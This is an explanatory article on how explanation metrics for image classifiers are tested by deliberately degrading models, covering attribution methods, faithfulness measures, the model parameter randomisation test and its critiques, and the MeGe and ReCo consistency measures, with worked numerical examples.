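# Testing explanation-quality metrics for image classifiers on deliberately degraded models

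## What explanation metrics measure and why they are tried on damaged classifiers

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. For one photograph it might return 0.92 for "panda" and 0.05 for "bear", and the label with the highest score becomes the prediction. The output includes no reason for the prediction. The network computes the scores using millions of numerical weights learned from labelled images, and nobody can read a reason directly off those weights.

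An attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map, is a common attempt to explain a classifier's prediction. It gives every pixel or region a number for how much that part of the image mattered to the classifier's score, and software usually draws it as a heat map over the picture. The procedure that produces the map is called an explanation method. There are dozens of methods, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a value of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in identical order).

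Anyone who wants an explanation therefore has to choose a method, and explanation metrics are meant to help with that choice. An explanation metric scores the quality of an attribution map, or of the method that produced it. One way to test whether the score can be trusted is to damage a classifier on purpose, by a known amount, and check whether the score changes as it should.

### Where attribution maps come from

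Gradient-based methods start from the gradient of the class score, which is how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. Saliency is the absolute value of that gradient at each pixel. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients at small steps between a reference image, often a black one, and the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added, which removes some of the speckle in raw gradients.

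Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map tends to be active where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. The resulting heatmaps show smooth blobs because they are enlarged from coarse grids.

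Masking methods need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion covers one patch at a time with a flat colour and records how far the classifier's score falls. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the image, then averages the masks, weighting each by the classifier's score for what remained visible. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) used 4,000 masks for ImageNet photographs and 1,000 for the smaller images in their other datasets.

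### The kinds of metric

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) distinguishes properties, such as faithfulness or robustness, from the metrics used to calculate them. Different metrics for the same property can lead to different conclusions, and the same metric names appear with different definitions in the eleven surveys the paper reviews.

Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a particular input. Faithfulness metrics change the image, usually by removing pixels, and compare the classifier's response with the attribution map. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, is the average squared difference between the score change the map implies and the actual change. No single faithfulness metric is the correct one. In *Navigating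 Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that any two of three measures, infidelity and two based on removal, can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. In their view, the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open, and each measure makes them differently.

An explanation method is robust if slightly altering an image changes its map only slightly. Max-sensitivity, a standard measure of robustness, is the largest change in the map when the image is altered within a small radius, so lower is better. Yeh and colleagues point out that a map that never changes gets a perfect score even though it explains nothing.

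Localisation metrics compare the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. For example, the pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. Recent ImageNet comparisons, such as *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), still use it alongside faithfulness measures. However, the outline shows where the object is, and the classifier may have relied on something else. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and gets a poor localisation score. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) describes this problem in general terms.

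Complexity metrics give better scores to explanations that concentrate attribution on fewer pixels. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) divides each pixel's absolute attribution by the total across all pixels and computes the entropy of the resulting shares. Entropy is zero when one pixel has all the attribution and highest when all pixels have equal shares. Neither this calculation nor the pointing game uses the classifier's scores, so damage to the classifier can change these metrics only by changing the attribution map.

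Consistency, as Fel and colleagues use the term, requires classifiers that disagree about an image to have different explanations for it as well. Their two metrics, mean generalizability (MeGe) and relative consistency (ReCo), compare explanations across retrained models.

Useless maps can score well on some of these measures. One common metric, average drop, shows the classifier only the highlighted part of the image and records how much its confidence falls. A map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score, because the classifier still sees everything. Combining metrics was meant to prevent this, since such a map scores badly on complexity, but *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) constructs naive maps that score well on both average drop and complexity.

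### Two faithfulness measures, worked through

Two faithfulness measures come up repeatedly in degradation experiments. The faithfulness correlation, written µF, has the following form in Bhatt and colleagues:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to b})\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$, $f(x)$ is the class score for the intact image, and $x_{S \to b}$ is the image with every pixel in the subset $S$ replaced by a baseline value $b$, such as black. The correlation is computed over many random subsets of the same size. If the map is faithful, replacing pixels with a large total attribution should lower the class score a lot.

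Take an invented image with only four patches, A to D, to which a classifier gives 0.90 for "cat". An attribution map assigns the patches 4, 3, 2 and 1. With subsets of two patches there are six cases:

| Patches removed | Summed attribution | Score after removal | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 5 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
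| B and D | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C and D | 3 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The summed attributions average 5 and the drops average 0.30. Multiplying each pair of deviations from these averages and adding up gives 1.6. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the attributions and 0.28 for the drops, so

$$\mu_F = \frac{1.6}{\sqrt{10 \times 0.28}} \approx 0.96$$

The reversed map (1, 2, 3, 4) would score −0.96. A map with the same value everywhere has no defined µF, because its sums never vary. A real photograph has too many subsets to try them all, so the software draws a random sample. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

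Pixel-flipping, also called deletion, removes pixels one after another from most to least important and records the class score after each step. One way to condense the resulting curve is the area under it:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{k} \frac{y_k + y_{k+1}}{2}\,(p_{k+1} - p_k)$$

where $y_k$ is the class score after step $k$ and $p_k$ the share of the image removed by then. A faithful map should make the score collapse early, so a low area is good. Suppose that removing A, B, C and D in turn takes the cat score from 0.90 to 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.30 (the small rise at the end means that patch D counted slightly against "cat"). The area is 0.40. Removing the patches in the reverse order gives 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.30, and an area of 0.80.

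Other papers report the area over the curve instead. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, use this version, which for a single image is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

with $L$ removal steps and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ of them. Now high is good. The cat example gives 2.30 / 5 = 0.46.

The choice of score matters when the classifier changes. Suppose a weaker classifier responds to the same patches in the same proportions but with every score halved, while the map stays the same. µF stays at 0.96, because scaling every score equally doesn't change a correlation. The area under the curve falls from 0.40 to 0.20, which counts as an improvement, while the area over the curve falls from 0.46 to 0.23, which counts as a deterioration. Both areas change only because the classifier is less confident,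 since the explanation is the same.

All these scores also depend on the baseline value. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) covered part of a satellite image of farmland with a black rectangle, and the classifier's score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image black, the score was still 0.38. A network trained on ordinary images gives unreliable scores for images with holes in them, so a drop may reflect the strangeness of the altered image more than the importance of the missing pixels. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the size of the removed patches also influences the results, as does the choice between scoring the predicted class and scoring the correct one. Gipiškis and Kurasova list correlated features that provide redundant evidence as a known failure case for deletion.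 For example, if either ear is enough to identify a cat, removing one barely changes the score.

### Why there is no answer key

A classifier can be scored against the correct labels that come with its test images. Scoring an explanation the same way would require the true reasons for the classifier's decision, pixel by pixel, and nobody has these for a neural network. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. They observe that a metric's output can't be verified either, because its input is an explanation that nobody can verify.

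Artificial images help only partly. A designer can decide that a certain shape determines the label, but the network may have learned some other cue that also works. Tomsett and colleagues tried to generate true maps from rule-based images of the kind psychologists use to test visual reasoning. They succeeded only with very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones.

Psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, distinguishes a test's reliability from its validity. A reliable metric gives stable answers under stable conditions, and a valid one measures what it is meant to measure. Bathroom scales that always read five kilograms too high are reliable but not valid. Tomsett and colleagues note that a metric must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone is not enough. Evidence that a metric is unreliable is therefore enough to cast doubt on it.

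They applied this to a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They checked whether a metric ranked explanation methods in the same order from one image to the next, and whether different faithfulness metrics agreed about the same maps. The metrics could be statistically unreliable for individual maps and were sensitive to details such as the replacement colour, and they did not appear to measure the same notion of fidelity.

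### The logic of a degradation test

A degradation test tries to partly assess a metric's validity without knowing the correct score for any image. The experimenter damages something by a known amount, predicts how the score should change if the metric measures what it is meant to measure, and compares the prediction with the result. The experimenter only needs to know that one condition is worse than another, though ideally several conditions form a graded series from intact to badly damaged.

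Hedström and colleagues expect a good metric's score to stay about the same when a disturbance is too small to change the predicted label, and to change clearly when the disturbance is large enough to change the label. Requiring both makes sense because a metric that always returned the same number would meet the first requirement but not the second.

Any prediction of how a metric should respond to a damaged classifier needs a justification, and for some metrics that justification is disputed. Researchers disagree, for example, on whether a faithfulness score should fall at all when the classifier gets worse. A surprising result is also ambiguous, because the score depends on the explanation method as well as the classifier. If the score stays flat, the metric may be insensitive, the damage may have left the classifier's reasons intact, the explanation method may produce much the same map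 whatever the weights are, or the prediction may have been wrong.

Fel and colleagues describe passing their test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good metric. For example, a metric that ignored the explanation and returned only the classifier's accuracy would pass, because its score would fall steadily as the damage increased.

Experimenters can damage three things. One is the classifier's weights, which they replace with random values or disturb with noise. This takes little compute because it needs no new training. They know exactly how much noise they added, but not how it changes the reasons for the classifier's predictions.

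Experimenters can also degrade a classifier through its training data. They can mislabel a chosen share of the images and train a new classifier on them, which weakens the link between what an image shows and the label the network learns to give it. Or they can plant a fault in the images themselves, such as a background that gives away the label. Training takes longer than adding noise, but a planted fault comes closest to providing a known correct explanation, because a faithful map must show the background if the classifier demonstrably depends on it.

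An experimenter can also damage the explanation itself, leaving the classifier intact and shuffling or corrupting the attributions. Any difference in score must then come from how the metric handles the attribution map. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tested six metrics this way, on tabular data instead of images. Infidelity failed on a permuted explanation, and the complexity and sparseness measures scored the damaged explanation better than the intact one.

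## Randomising weights and labels to test saliency maps

Later degradation tests build on the experiment that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They first compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The two can look very similar, although an edge detector uses no classifier or training data. A person can therefore find a map convincing even when it contains no information about the network.

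The test is to destroy what a network has learned and check whether its saliency maps change. If an explanation method produces the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map can't help find faults in the trained one.

### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues used an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also trained two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes). Cascading randomisation, their main procedure, has four steps:

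1. Compute the attribution map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which outputs the class scores, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomises the weights of Inception v3 in 17 successive blocks because the network has many layers. The random weights come from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. The paper also tests independent randomisation, which replaces the weights of a single layer and leaves every other layer as trained. This isolates how much a map depends on that layer.

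"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps using four similarity measures. Two were Spearman's rank correlations, one computed on the signed attributions and the other on their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth was the correlation between edge directions in the two maps. As a baseline for no similarity, the paper compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

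| Method | Random weights | Permuted training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit stays positive |

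Guided Backpropagation became the standard example of a method that fails. It computes the gradient of the class score but discards negative values at each unit on the way back, which produces crisp, attractive maps. The maps did not change under cascading randomisation on any of the networks or datasets, and they hardly changed whichever single layer was randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole of a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map for an X-ray stayed virtually the same.

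*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* offers a partial explanation of why edges appear in saliency maps even when the weights are random. It uses a very small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it gave a positive result. In a uniform area this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. The paper suggests that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

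The results for Integrated Gradients and for gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel values) depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks were randomised. The rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

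An invented example shows how this can happen. Take four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the trained network's gradients are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the gradient × input map is (0.9, −0.6, 0.3, −0.1). If randomisation changes the gradients to −1, −1, +1 and +1, the map becomes (−0.9, −0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The network affects only the signs here, so the absolute values in both maps are the pixel brightnesses and their rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, the rank correlation is −0.2.

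The similarity measure affected other results too. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed close to Guided Backpropagation's, at the top of the range.

### Training on permuted labels

In the other half of the experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, then trained the small networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can only do this by memorising individual images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures. On new images, the networks were no more accurate than guessing.

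They then explained the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels. If the maps agree, the method can't be explaining the relationship between images and labels, since only one of the networks has learned it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation did better than it had with random weights, though its maps still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients maps also kept the shape of the digit. The method multiplies by the input, and MNIST backgrounds are zero, so its maps are blank outside the digit whatever the network has learned.

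Both methods completely randomise the layers or labels they affect. Fel and colleagues later degraded models less severely, adding noise to some of the weights or shuffling 5 to 30% of the labels.

### From a test of methods to a metric

Adebayo and colleagues were testing explanation methods, and their experiment says nothing directly about whether metrics such as µF or deletion are any good. The similarity measures were only instruments for comparing maps. But other researchers soon began to use the procedure itself as a metric, under the name model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define its score as

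$$q_{\text{MPRT}} = \rho(e, \hat{e}_l)$$

where $e$ is the map from the trained network, $\hat{e}_l$ is the map after randomisation from the top down to layer $l$, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. Lower is better.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the procedure as a check on their correctness. A later review, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), classes it as a measure of fidelity. In climate science, *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) averages the correlation over all layers to get a single score for each explanation method.

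The procedure was originally used to test whether a saliency map changes at all when the weights do. Using it as a metric to rank methods also requires assuming that a map which changes more is a better explanation, and most of the criticism concerns that assumption.

### Why noisy maps score well

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that weight randomisation ranks saliency methods differently from faithfulness measures. Using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the 30 patches with the highest attributions, one after another, and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although those three had beaten it under weight randomisation. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class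 score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed, also clearly beat the same three methods.

This disagreement doesn't show which measure is at fault, because faithfulness measures have their own problems with altered images, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Their mathematical argument is better evidence, because it does not rely on occlusion. For patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps, SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares the average values of the patches, and the other compares their patterns:

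$$s(A,B)=\frac{2\operatorname{cov}(A,B)+c}{\operatorname{var}(A)+\operatorname{var}(B)+c}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and $s$ equals $c/(\operatorname{var}(A)+\operatorname{var}(B)+c)$, the lowest value possible when the covariance is not negative. An explanation method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent score.

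Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and mean squared error, so switching to either measure doesn't solve the problem. The problem matters in practice because the gradients of deep networks vary from pixel to pixel much like noise. The gradient may have done well in 2018 partly because of this noise, and the score can't distinguish the noise from real dependence on the weights.

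### What survives randomisation from the top

Their other objection concerns the damaged network. When only the upper layers are random, the classifier can be written as

$$f(x,\theta_R)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the intact lower layers, $g$ for the upper ones and $\theta_R$ for the random weights. If the lower layers do not respond to some pixel, nothing above them can respond to it either. A faithful map should give that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should partly agree.

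Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of a trained VGG-16 network and randomised the rest, using five different random draws. In the LRP maps, skin, grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant after randomisation, while the outlines of objects such as a fish and a flagstick stayed prominent.

Prominent regions tend to survive for a statistical reason. Suppose that one group of units in the last intact layer has activations at least $K$ times as large as those of another group, and that the weights above them are random with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution to a unit in the next layer is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution matches or exceeds it is at most

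$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}}\right)$$

where $n_S$ and $n_L$ are the numbers of units in the small and large groups. With equal numbers and $K = 5$, this is about 6%. With four times as many small activations it is still only about 12%. The regions that strongly activated the trained network's lower layers therefore usually dominate the output of the randomised network as well.

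Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more. Their skip connections add the input of a group of layers to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. Because the network had changed little, a map that changed a lot would have been less faithful.

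Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a randomised network can serve as a known failure. Hedström and colleagues randomised VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from the top down and from the bottom up. In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.001, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, as soon as one layer was randomised. Yet the maps changed faster when randomisation started at the bottom, and Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by the top-down order, clearly responded to the bottom-up one. A classifier can perform at chance while its lower layers still pick out the same parts of the image. Randomising from the bottom, or randomising every layer, gives a much better reason to expect a different map.

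Binder and colleagues do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the weights changes the explanation at all, not to rank the methods whose explanations do change.

### When the task hides the difference

Even full randomisation may leave a map unchanged for a legitimate reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a trained network should use the digit in an MNIST image, and that a random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else. The maps then agree even though the method has worked correctly on both networks. ImageNet photographs may have a similar problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

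Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter explains. They propose averaging the difference between the maps over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x;M')$ is the map from a random network. The last factor is the probability that the image came from task $t$. The 2018 test is the special case that includes only ordinary tasks.

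They then built tasks in which a trained and a random network should rely on different parts of the image:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. For an intact digit, the Guided Backpropagation map from this network differed clearly from the random network's map.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name.
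- They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and always used the same group of classes to set the label. After training to about 77% accuracy, the network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both pictures.

Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed in all these cases. The evidence is a set of example maps, without similarity scores over a whole test set, but it is enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network. These results don't make the method safe to use on ordinary images. On the standard MNIST task, its maps for trained and random networks were still nearly identical, so someone looking at a map could not tell which network had produced it.

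*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failed check applies to a combination of method, network and task. A random network is therefore useful as a known failure in tests of metrics only if its correct explanation differs from the trained network's. This difference is much more likely for images with two competing objects than for images with one.

### Two repaired versions

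The workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two modified tests, which Hedström and colleagues examined again in 2024. One of these, Smooth MPRT, adds slight random noise to the image 50 times and averages the 50 resulting maps. It repeats this at each stage of randomisation, which starts from the bottom layer. Averaging removes much of the speckle, so a method can no longer score well just because its maps are noisy.

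As expected, gradient-based methods did worse, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. But the overall comparison changed little. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The test also needs more compute, and it is poorly suited to SmoothGrad because SmoothGrad already averages over noisy images.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps altogether. It computes one map from the trained network and one from a fully randomised network, then measures how much more disordered the second is:

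$$q_{\text{eMPRT}}=\frac{\xi(\hat{e})-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

To calculate $\xi$, the software sorts a map's attribution values into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the bin counts before and after randomisation. The score is the relative increase in entropy, where higher is better, so a rise from 2.0 to 3.0 gives 0.5. A map of pure noise has about the same entropy both times, so it should score close to zero rather than near the top.

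Hedström and colleagues compared ten explanation methods, plus random attributions as a control, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. The random control ranked lower than under the original test, though in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one form of LRP ranked even lower. No method ranked best in every setting, and none produced attributions as disordered as the random control's, even when the whole network was random.

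They conclude that all ten methods perform poorly in absolute terms. The poor results could also mean that the test requires too much disorder in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues had shown that even a random filter responds to edges, so a faithful map of a random network may well contain visible structure.

To check whether the new tests were more reliable, Hedström and colleagues scored all three versions on how stable they stayed under small disturbances and how strongly they reacted to large ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of explanation methods, the efficient version came first nine times, the smooth version seven times and the original never. But the margins were often small. The average scores were 0.65 for the efficient version, 0.62 for the smooth one and 0.61 for the original. For one group of methods on VGG-16, the scores were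 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650.

### Later measures and current use

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, propose a broader measure, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, which scores how well distortions in the explanation line up with distortions in the model, allowing for non-linear responses in both. They applied it to classifiers of images, text and tables. This kind of measure suits the ResNet-34 case, in which the class scores and the map both changed little. The map would score poorly on the original test because it was stable, but it should not be penalised for this under a measure of alignment.

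Other groups have adopted the efficient version, partly because it needs only two maps per image. Klotz and colleagues included it among their metrics for satellite images. Because the original test would have taken too much compute, *REPEAT* (2024) used the efficient version on uncertainty maps, which show how certain an explanation's estimate of each pixel's importance is.

The original test also remains in use. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied it to a method that explains why a network represents two inputs as similar or different. It randomised layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time. After one layer was randomised, rank correlations with the original map were between 0.09 and 0.30. The paper takes this as confirmation that the method depends on what the network has learned. Binder and colleagues accept this yes-or-no use of the test. Noisy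 maps could also produce low correlations, but the original maps had visible structures that disappeared once one layer was randomised.

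## Measuring whether explanations survive retraining: MeGe and ReCo

MeGe and ReCo compare properly trained networks that have learned from slightly different parts of the same data, whereas the randomisation tests compare a trained network with a degraded one. If the networks have learned the same general rules, their explanation maps for an image should be similar whenever they all classify it correctly. When only one of them classifies it correctly, the maps should differ.

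Fel and Vigouroux proposed MeGe and ReCo in *Representativity & Consistency Measures for Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2020). They published a revised version with Rémi Cadène and Thomas Serre at the computer vision conference WACV in January 2022. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), also describes the measures.

### From stable predictions to stable explanations

The idea comes from algorithmic stability, a concept in learning theory. A training algorithm is stable if changing a single training example hardly affects what the trained model predicts. Fel uses the definition of Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in which an algorithm $A$ has uniform stability $\xi$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in at most one example,

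$$\sup_{x}\big|\ell(A(x;D),y)-\ell(A(x;D'),y)\big|\le \xi$$

Here $A(x;D)$ is the prediction for input $x$ after training on $D$, $y$ is the label, $\ell$ is the loss (a penalty for wrong predictions), and sup means the worst case over all inputs. When $\xi$ is small, no single example has much influence, which limits overfitting.

MeGe applies this idea to attribution maps. Suppose a classifier recognises pandas by the dark areas around their eyes. It could have learned this from many photographs, so the map for any one of them should change little if the classifier is retrained without it. If the map changes a lot, the classifier may have relied on something specific to that photograph.

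The comparison always uses two maps of the same image. Objects change position, orientation and size between photographs, so comparing maps of different images would not be a reliable test of generality. Two such maps can highlight different pixels because a feature such as an eye has moved, or highlight the same pixels for different reasons.

### Five classifiers, each missing a fifth of the data

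Removing images one at a time would require a new classifier for every image. The procedure therefore removes a fifth of the dataset at once:

1. Split the dataset at random into five equal parts.
2. Train five classifiers with the same architecture, each on four of the five parts, and check that their accuracies are within about 3% of each other.
3. Compute the attribution map of every image with all five classifiers.
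4. For each image, take the one classifier that did not train on it, and measure the distance between its map and each of the other four maps.

Five classifiers form ten pairs, but only four count for any one image. In the other six, both classifiers trained on the image and might give the same map because both memorised it.

With this shortcut, the training sets of the two classifiers in a pair differ by much more than one image, since each includes a fifth of the dataset that is missing from the other. The formal description also assumes a deterministic training algorithm, but networks normally start from random weights. A large distance may therefore reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

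The distances go into two sets. The agreeing set, $S^{=}$, contains the distances from pairs in which both classifiers chose the correct label, and the disagreeing set, $S^{\neq}$, contains those from pairs in which exactly one did. Distances from pairs in which both classifiers were wrong go into neither set. Two wrong classifiers may have chosen the same label or different ones, so it is unclear whether their maps should match. Even when they made the same mistake, their maps are poor evidence of a good general rule.

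As a result, which images count depends on the classifiers' accuracy. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 78% of images and make their mistakes independently (a simplification, because one of them has trained on the image). Both are right on 61% of images, exactly one is right on 34%, and neither is right on 5%. At 50% accuracy, the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%. A badly damaged classifier therefore has a small agreeing set, which probably consists of the easier images.

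### The formulas and a worked example

MeGe converts the average distance in the agreeing set into a score that reaches 1 when the maps are identical:

$$\mathrm{MeGe}=\left(1+\frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta\in S^{=}}\delta\right)^{-1}$$

ReCo measures how well a single threshold $\lambda$ can separate the two sets, with agreeing distances below it and disagreeing distances above it. With $S$ for both sets together, the thesis defines

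$$\mathrm{TPR}(\lambda)=\frac{|\{\delta\in S^{=}:\delta\le\lambda\}|}{|\{\delta\in S:\delta\le\lambda\}|},\qquad \mathrm{TNR}(\lambda)=\frac{|\{\delta\in S^{\neq}:\delta>\lambda\}|}{|\{\delta\in S:\delta>\lambda\}|}$$

$$\mathrm{ReCo}=\max_{\lambda\in S}\;\mathrm{TPR}(\lambda)+\mathrm{TNR}(\lambda)-1$$

Take an invented case with agreeing distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and disagreeing distances of 0.35 and 0.6. The agreeing distances average 0.3, so MeGe is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. For ReCo, each distance serves in turn as the threshold:

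| Threshold | TPR as printed | TNR as printed | Sum minus 1 | Sum minus 1 with the usual rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.6, nothing lies above the threshold, so the TNR as printed is undefined. The best threshold is 0.4, which gives a ReCo of 0.80.

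Fel and Vigouroux considered a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They rejected it because it can be large even when the order is wrong and classifiers that disagree give more similar maps than classifiers that agree. They also tried averaging over all thresholds instead of taking the best one, and got similar results.

The 2020 paper first uses "consistency" to mean how similar explanations are across models that have learned the same task, which is closer to what MeGe measures. The thesis redefines it as the absence of logical contradictions, which fits ReCo better because one explanation should not justify two opposite decisions.

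Each measure compensates for a weakness in the other. An edge detector ignores the classifier, so it returns the same map every time. All the distances are therefore zero, which gives a perfect MeGe score of 1, but its ReCo score is 0 because no threshold can separate the two sets. Random noise scores badly on MeGe because it never repeats, although Binder and colleagues showed that it can score well under weight randomisation.

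### Rates that depend on how often classifiers disagree

TPR and TNR stand for true positive rate and true negative rate. The true positive rate is usually the share of all agreeing distances that lie at or below the threshold, and the true negative rate is the share of all disagreeing distances that lie above it. The printed formulas instead divide by all distances at or below the threshold for TPR and all distances above it for TNR, which gives what medical statisticians call predictive values. A positive predictive value is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, while the true positive rate is the chance that someone with the disease tests positive. With the usual rates, the best score in the example is 0.75, at a threshold of 0.3.

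Predictive values change with the proportions of agreeing and disagreeing distances. If each agreeing distance in the example occurs ten times, as though the classifiers agreed far more often, ReCo rises from 0.80 to 0.98. If each disagreeing distance occurs ten times instead, ReCo rises to 0.95. With the usual rates, the score stays at 0.75 in both cases.

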